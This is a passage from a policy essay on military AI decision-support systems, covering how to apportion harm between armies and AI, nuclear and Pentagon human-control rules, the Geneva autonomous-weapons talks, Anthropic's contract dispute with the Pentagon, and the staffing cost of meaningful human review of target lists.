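All three accounts treat AI as adding to the danger or, at best, leaving it unchanged. Many officers would say it reduces the danger, because better information means fewer strikes on the wrong building. ARI, which argues for stricter limits on autonomous attacks, calls Maven the clearest available example of AI improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors. The mistaken strikes in Belgrade and Kunduz show how much room for improvement there was without AI.

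Whether fewer people die also depends on how an army uses better tools. Greater accuracy should save lives if the army needs to destroy 50 missile launchers and stops once it has, but if it adds targets for as long as it can find them, total deaths can rise even as every strike becomes more accurate. Scharre cites the Gatling gun, a forerunner of the machine gun, as a historical warning. Its inventor had seen the bloodshed of the American Civil War and hoped that a gun that did the work of many soldiers would mean smaller armies and fewer deaths, but machine guns went on to kill enormous numbers of soldiers in the First World War.

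AI may also make wars more or less frequent, and Scharre sees arguments for both. Governments can count an enemy's tanks and aircraft more easily than they can compare its algorithms with their own, so a government that overestimates its AI may attack in the mistaken belief that it will win. But AI that helps detect troops gathering near a border makes a surprise attack harder. American intelligence detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, although Russia invaded anyway.

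### Dividing the blame

An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from armies and how much from AI. Suppose we could measure the harm in four versions of the world.

| World | Harm |
|---|---|
| No rival armies, no AI | 0 |
| Rival armies without AI | 10 |
| AI without rival armies | 1 |
| Rival armies and AI | 20 |

In the last world, removing AI reduces the harm from 20 to 10, and removing the armies reduces it from 20 to 1. These reductions of 10 and 19 add up to 29, more than the total harm, because 9 of the 20 points exist only when armies and AI are both present. For example, AI can help an army attack more targets than its staff can check. Removing either the armies or AI removes those 9 points, so the sum counts them twice.

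Because of those 9 points, there is no single correct way to split the blame from the numbers alone. If we start with the armies and then add AI, we attribute 10 points to each. If we start with AI and then add the armies, we attribute 1 point to AI and 19 to the armies. Averaging the two orders gives 5.5 to AI and 14.5 to the armies, and game theorists often use such averages to divide shared costs. But someone could prefer another rule without being wrong about the facts.

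The example also shows where the three accounts differ. In it, people who call AI one more tool are right that armies alone do more harm than AI alone, but adding AI to the armies doubles the harm. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares would put the harm from AI alone much higher than 1, because they think a sufficiently capable AI could do most of its damage without any army. Officers who expect AI to make war more accurate would reject the figure of 20 for armies with AI. The next table shows how much the savings depend on these disputes.

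| Assumption | Armies alone | AI alone | Both | Saved by removing AI | Saved by removing armies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 19 |
| AI is dangerous in any institution | 10 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| AI makes war less deadly | 10 | 1 | 7 | −3 | 6 |

In the second row, removing the armies achieves almost nothing, because the AI does nearly as much harm without them. In the third row, removing AI makes things worse. In the first two rows, removing AI reduces the danger by the same 10 points, because the reduction depends only on how dangerous the world is with both and with armies alone. So two people can disagree about whether AI would be dangerous in a world without armies and still agree on what removing it from this one would achieve.

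The table treats rival armies as either present or absent, so it leaves out a case that Critch's account needs, in which two armies use AI but still review targets carefully. No one knows how much harm there would be in that case, but if it were 12, ending the race would reduce the harm by 8 points while both the armies and the AI remained. The two-army model also implies that ending the race would reduce harm, since the loss in that model comes from both sides being fast. The Gaza campaign suggests that ending a race would not always help, because Israel adopted the 20-second check without facing a faster enemy.

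### Limits on AI or limits on arms

A government choosing a policy needs to know how much harm each available measure would prevent and whether the measure would last, not who deserves more of the blame. In the first example, the armies caused more of the harm under almost any rule for dividing responsibility, but nobody expects governments to abolish armies, so the realistic options are partial measures.

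To compare them, suppose that *a* is the share of present arms that remains, that *m* is the share of present AI use that remains, and that the harm is

10*a* + 1*m* + 9*am*

With arms and AI use at their present levels, the formula gives a harm of 20. Halving AI use reduces this to 15. Governments would have to cut arms by about 26 per cent to save the same 5 points. If halving AI use is easier than that, a limit on AI is the better choice, even for someone who blames the armies. Doing both would save about 8.8 points rather than 10, because each cut leaves less harm for the other to prevent. By the same reasoning, if one limit fails, the other becomes more valuable. Real harm is unlikely to follow such a neat formula, and a small cut in the most dangerous weapons might do far more than a large cut in rifles.

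What a limit on AI should cover depends on how much harm AI could do by itself. In the first example, keeping AI out of armies but allowing it elsewhere would leave 11 points of harm, 10 from the armies and 1 from the AI, and prevent 9. If AI alone could do 18 points of harm, the same limit would leave at least 18 and prevent at most 2. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore care more about what civilian laboratories build than about what armies buy. Someone who thinks the harm comes from armies using AI too quickly has good reason to concentrate on military use.

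Limits on military AI can also target those 9 points without banning the software. An army could keep AI that merges reports and still require an independent photograph before each strike. But if its commanders think their enemy gains 4 by skipping the photograph, they will be tempted to drop the requirement once a war begins. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that arms control is possible because one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain. This is also true in the model, where both armies prefer 3 to 2. To reach 3, each army has to believe that the other is keeping the agreement.

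Limits on arms are easier to verify than limits on AI because inspectors can measure physical objects. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, they used neutron readings to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* points out that no comparable test exists for harmful behaviour in AI. Scharre adds that a country can let others count its missile silos, but letting them inspect its targeting software and procedures could show them how to defeat it.

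Yet inspection has not been enough to preserve arms limits. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, although both countries knew how to verify compliance.

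## Rules that require a human decision

Other rules allow both the weapons and the software and only require a person to make certain decisions. Nuclear-armed governments have promised this for launching their nuclear weapons, the Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons generally, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed a treaty for more than a decade. Most of these rules concern the moment when someone uses force. A decision-support system has done most of its work by then, so even a strict rule about that moment can leave the system's advice unregulated.

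### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not joined the United States in such a statement before. The statement appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting and created no legal duty.

Britain had promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which openly allows for such use. France, Britain and the United States promised in a paper for that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" gives this promise the widest reach, since a missile warning informs a decision.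 But a human can be involved in a warning that software has mostly prepared. Russia took part in neither statement.

The US Congress wrote a narrower version into law in December 2024, in the annual defence act. The act says that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". This is a statement of policy with no penalties, and it protects human control over the steps that follow the president's decision more than over those that lead up to it.

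All these commitments rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They still allow AI to report that an attack is under way, estimate how certain that is and rank the possible responses. American officers want some of this help. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

The United States has long relied on two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. Suppose an AI system combined the data from both and gave the president a single figure, a 90 per cent likelihood of attack. He would still decide, as every promise of human control requires, but he might not learn that the radars had detected nothing. To protect his decision, a rule would have to cover the warning too,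 for example by requiring officers to show him the evidence from each kind of sensor separately.

Other countries could not check whether a government kept such a rule, or even the existing promises. An order from a president who studied the evidence for ten minutes looks the same from outside as one from a president who accepted a machine's answer in ten seconds. The existing promises also require little sacrifice, because few leaders would want to give up the power to launch.

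### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main US rule on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. It also doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon released the directive.

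Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version. American diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of judgment varies from case to case. A crew facing 40 incoming rockets can decide little more than whether to switch on its defences, whereas a pilot looking at one building can decide whether to attack it. This is a fair point, but the word lets the people who must follow the rule decide how much judgment it requires.

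The Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy in weapons: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous. Just Security roughly equates the first with a human in the loop and the second with a human on the loop.

The directive appears to cover only some advisory software. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out a program that only produces a ranked list. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the ones he has selected. So the directive probably covers ranking software built into a missile battery but not a separate program that ranks the same targets for a whole headquarters, although the separate program affects far more strikes. Even where the directive applies, an operator can "select" a target by approving it on a screen, and the definition does not set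 how long he must look or what evidence he must see.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the Defense Secretary 90 days to update the directive and requiring a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum's definition of "controllability" may indicate how the directive will change. It defines the term as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action, which a person on the loop could do without approving anything.

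### Doctrine and oversight for advisory software

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, its official procedure for choosing what to attack, bears more directly on decision support. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text for a report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that faster wars and enemies' use of AI may require completely autonomous systems.

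The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not necessarily contradict the chapter, since the official was describing the present, but someone still has to decide which decisions are critical.

The existing rules that most clearly cover advisory software are weak. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's strategy documents emphasise that AI supports personnel and that military leaders remain responsible for decisions. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six principles for responsible AI, which call for testing and monitoring. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) recent review, told NPR in the report carried by KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction".

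Few people are available to help units apply the principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, recorded 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. In the same month, the division responsible for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). That is one person for every 126 uses, although the division advises the teams that build AI rather than supervising each project. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. The council where its branches discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

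Officials said they were unlikely to hire more staff while the office was restructuring. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after they were published. Its leaders' priorities are a better guide to what will happen. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

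Congress could extend the directive's language to planning. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. The planning clause would apply directly to decision support, but the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve. The Senate had not yet debated the bill when NOTUS reported on it. In June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, *S. 4697* (2026), on the design and safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

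### Two more years in Geneva

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has a review conference every five years, and the latest ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026).

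The conference left that question open and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference used "develop" instead.

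Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, A News reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

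The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can delay an agreement that most others want. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" that rule. The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might also leave out some of the largest armies. The consensus rule keeps those countries in the talks, though it also gives them a reason to stay while agreeing to little.

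Even a binding treaty would probably not cover decision support. The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, and a system like Lavender falls outside that category as long as an officer approves each name, even after a 20-second check. Such a treaty could even give armies a reason to keep an officer who approves every name.

The law of war applies more broadly because it binds people, whatever tools they use. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. An army with enough staff to check a target for ten minutes would struggle to argue that only a 20-second check was feasible. But courts rarely examine such arguments, and what is feasible depends on what an officer knew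 at the time, which may be only what the software showed him.

| Rule | What people must do | Legal force | Reaches AI that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | No |
| US, British and French commitment, 2022 | Control actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | None | Partly |
| US defence act, 2024 | Take positive action to carry out a nuclear order | Statement of policy | No |
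| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over force | Binding within the Pentagon | Only within a weapon system |
| Principles for responsible AI, 2021 | Oversee, test and monitor AI | None | Yes |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Probably not |
| Law of war | Do what is feasible to verify each target | Binding | Yes, through the person who attacks |

### Anthropic's limits

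A supplier can also impose limits through its contract. Anthropic allowed its language model Claude to work on secret Pentagon networks but prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with six months to phase them out where necessary. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

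Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of a person's life.

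The Pentagon answered that it did not want to do either of these things and that the law and its own policies already restricted them. It mainly objected to a private company having a say over military operations. Officers cannot pause an operation to ask a supplier whether a use is permitted, and voters cannot remove a supplier whose judgment they dislike.

The Pentagon has a strong argument about who should decide, but it offers less reassurance about autonomous weapons, because no US law bans them and the department can rewrite its own directive, as Trump told it to do three months later. Contract limits are also fragile if a competitor will accept looser ones. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, though it said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

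Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But by the start of October, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The June memorandum had meanwhile made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) read this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

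Throughout the dispute, neither side objected to Claude's work on target information inside Maven. Amodei had named intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses he supported. Therefore, even if Anthropic had won every point, Claude could still have done the same work in the Iran campaign.

### Reasons to require approval

The first argument for requiring a person to approve what an advisory system proposes is accountability. US Department of Defense policy requires people who authorise the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. An officer who could face a court or an inquiry has a reason to examine a proposal more carefully. But punishment is often unlikely. The Pentagon punished nobody for the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians, including seven children. In practice, requiring approval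 is more likely to ensure that someone can explain the decision than that someone is punished for it. That explanation is still useful for the next review.

Requiring human approval can also slow an escalating crisis, and a government can slow it further by requiring approval from someone more senior. If a colonel normally approves strikes near a border, the government can require a general's signature for a week and then a minister's. A minister who sees ten requests together may also notice that each strike responds to the enemy's reaction to the one before, which ten colonels who see one request each would probably miss.

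The third reason is that rules and training data cannot cover every situation. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recalls lying hidden with other American soldiers in the Afghan mountains in 2004, when a girl of perhaps five or six walked around them with some goats. She was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting, but nobody in the team considered it. A program that recognised enemy scouts by their behaviour could have correctly identified her as a scout and still been wrong to recommend an attack.

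This argument works well for people who can see what is happening. It is weaker for an officer in a distant headquarters whose screen shows coordinates and the words "enemy observer, confidence 94 per cent", but does not show that the observer is a child.

### Speed, accuracy and blame

Many officers object that human approval is too slow. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and an army that waits for signatures may lose to one that does not. The objection is right about missile defence, but a rule can make an exception that lets a commander decide in advance to switch on an automatic defence in a limited area for a limited time, as crews of Aegis ships can. Most entries on a target list are much less urgent. Even with such exceptions, the fear that an enemy will skip its own checks gives an army a reason to cut review where it has time.

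A second objection is that people may be less accurate than the software they are checking, so overruling it could make the results worse. This would count against a rule that let a tired reviewer add targets the software had rejected, but it counts less against a rule that requires the person and the software to agree before an attack.

Suppose an army may attack a house only if a person and a machine each judge it to be military. If each wrongly labels 10 of every 100 civilian houses as military, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 in 100, even if the person is no more accurate than the machine. But more real targets will escape. If each also misses 10 per cent of real military targets, requiring agreement loses 19 per cent of them. An army that could not accept that loss would have to say so and decide how many civilian houses it was prepared to hit instead.

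This reply works only if the reviewer has evidence of his own, since otherwise he will share many of the software's mistakes.

The third objection concerns fairness. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. A lieutenant whose superiors give him 20 seconds, a wrong label and a quota should not bear most of the blame for the strike. The objection is correct, but it is a reason to give him more power or to blame someone else. Under the law on command responsibility, superiors can be criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them.

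Most wrongful strikes are errors rather than crimes, so criminal law will seldom apply. Armed forces could instead record who set the time allowed for each check, the quota and the acceptable error rate, and begin any inquiry with those people. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, drafts procedures for individual units because official doctrine does not yet provide them. Such procedures can protect a junior officer only if his superiors respect a refusal.

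### What a real check would cost

Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals a day and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. Reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could finish them in less than six hours.

The unit would need more than 21 reviewers, because people need breaks and the war continues at weekends. If each reviewer did six hours of actual work a day, five days a week, it would need about 40. If a second person independently checked every proposal, it would need about 80. Together with a 20-person Maven cell, that makes 100 people, about a twentieth of the staff behind the 2003 cell. An army could therefore check proposals carefully and still keep most of the staff savings that the software makes possible.

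A single commander who gave ten minutes to each proposal could decide only 48 in an eight-hour day. He would have to delegate most decisions to other officers or approve them in batches. If he delegates, those officers need real authority to refuse proposals. Otherwise, even after 167 hours of checking, the commander will sign whatever reaches him. The reviewers also need independent evidence to check the proposals against, and aircraft and satellites may not be able to supply 1,000 new photographs a day.

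The benefit is harder to calculate, because nobody has measured how many more errors officers catch when they have more time. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch 10 of them when they spend 20 seconds on each proposal and 40 when they spend ten minutes. The longer check takes about 161 more hours and stops 30 more wrong strikes, so stopping each one takes a little over five hours of work, which is very little compared with a family's lives. If the longer check caught only two more errors, each would take about 80 hours, and the army would do better to spend that time finding independent evidence.

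Reviewers need not spend the same time on every proposal. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 proposals are for targets near civilians and the rest are for isolated military equipment. Half an hour for each of the 200 takes 100 hours, and three minutes for each of the other 800 takes 40. The total of 140 hours is less than before, although the dangerous proposals get three times as long as before. The weakness is in the sorting, because if the software decides which targets are near civilians, a school that it has listed as a depot will get the three-minute check.

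### Human judgment before the list

People make some decisions before any target list exists, when they have more time to think. *Meaningful Human Command* argues for command rather than individual approval, which implies that people should put much of their effort into these earlier decisions. They could test the system, set the score at which someone becomes a target, and limit how many proposals the unit handles each day.

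Tests can establish roughly how often a system is wrong. If testers check *n* typical proposals and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. It takes 300 clean results to show that the rate is under 1 per cent, and 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1 per cent. The tests have to resemble wartime conditions, and the count starts again after any important change to the software. The June memorandum helps because it bars suppliers from making material changes without the government's knowledge. But a commander who knows that 1 per cent of entries are wrong does not know which ones, so somebody still has to check the list for errors, such as a school listed by mistake.

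Setting the threshold means deciding how many mistakes to accept, and an average error rate can make a lower threshold look safer than it is. Suppose that a threshold of 90 lists 400 people, 16 of them (4 per cent) wrongly. Lowering it to 80 lists 1,000 people, 100 of them (10 per cent) wrongly. Of the 600 added names, 84 are wrong, which is 14 per cent. A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold should see the error rate for the added names. He should also have to make the decision himself, in writing, so that staff cannot lower the threshold when the list is short.

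A limit on daily volume links the number of proposals to the people available to check them:

maximum proposals a day = reviewers × hours each works × 60 ÷ minutes per check

Ten reviewers who work eight hours and spend ten minutes on each check can handle 480 proposals a day. If five fall ill, the limit drops to 240. Without a limit, the other five would probably try to handle all 480 in five minutes each. A commander who wants 1,000 has to request 11 more reviewers or permission to exceed the limit, and his superiors learn from either request that the unit is short of time.

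Such a limit would be unpopular at the start of a war, when targets are most numerous and commanders most fear falling behind. An exception for emergencies would be reasonable if a senior officer had to approve it and it expired after a day or two. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the number of approvals in the system's log with the number of reviewers on duty. They could not tell from the log whether reviewers had used the ten minutes to think, so they would also need to check how often reviewers asked for more evidence or refused approval.
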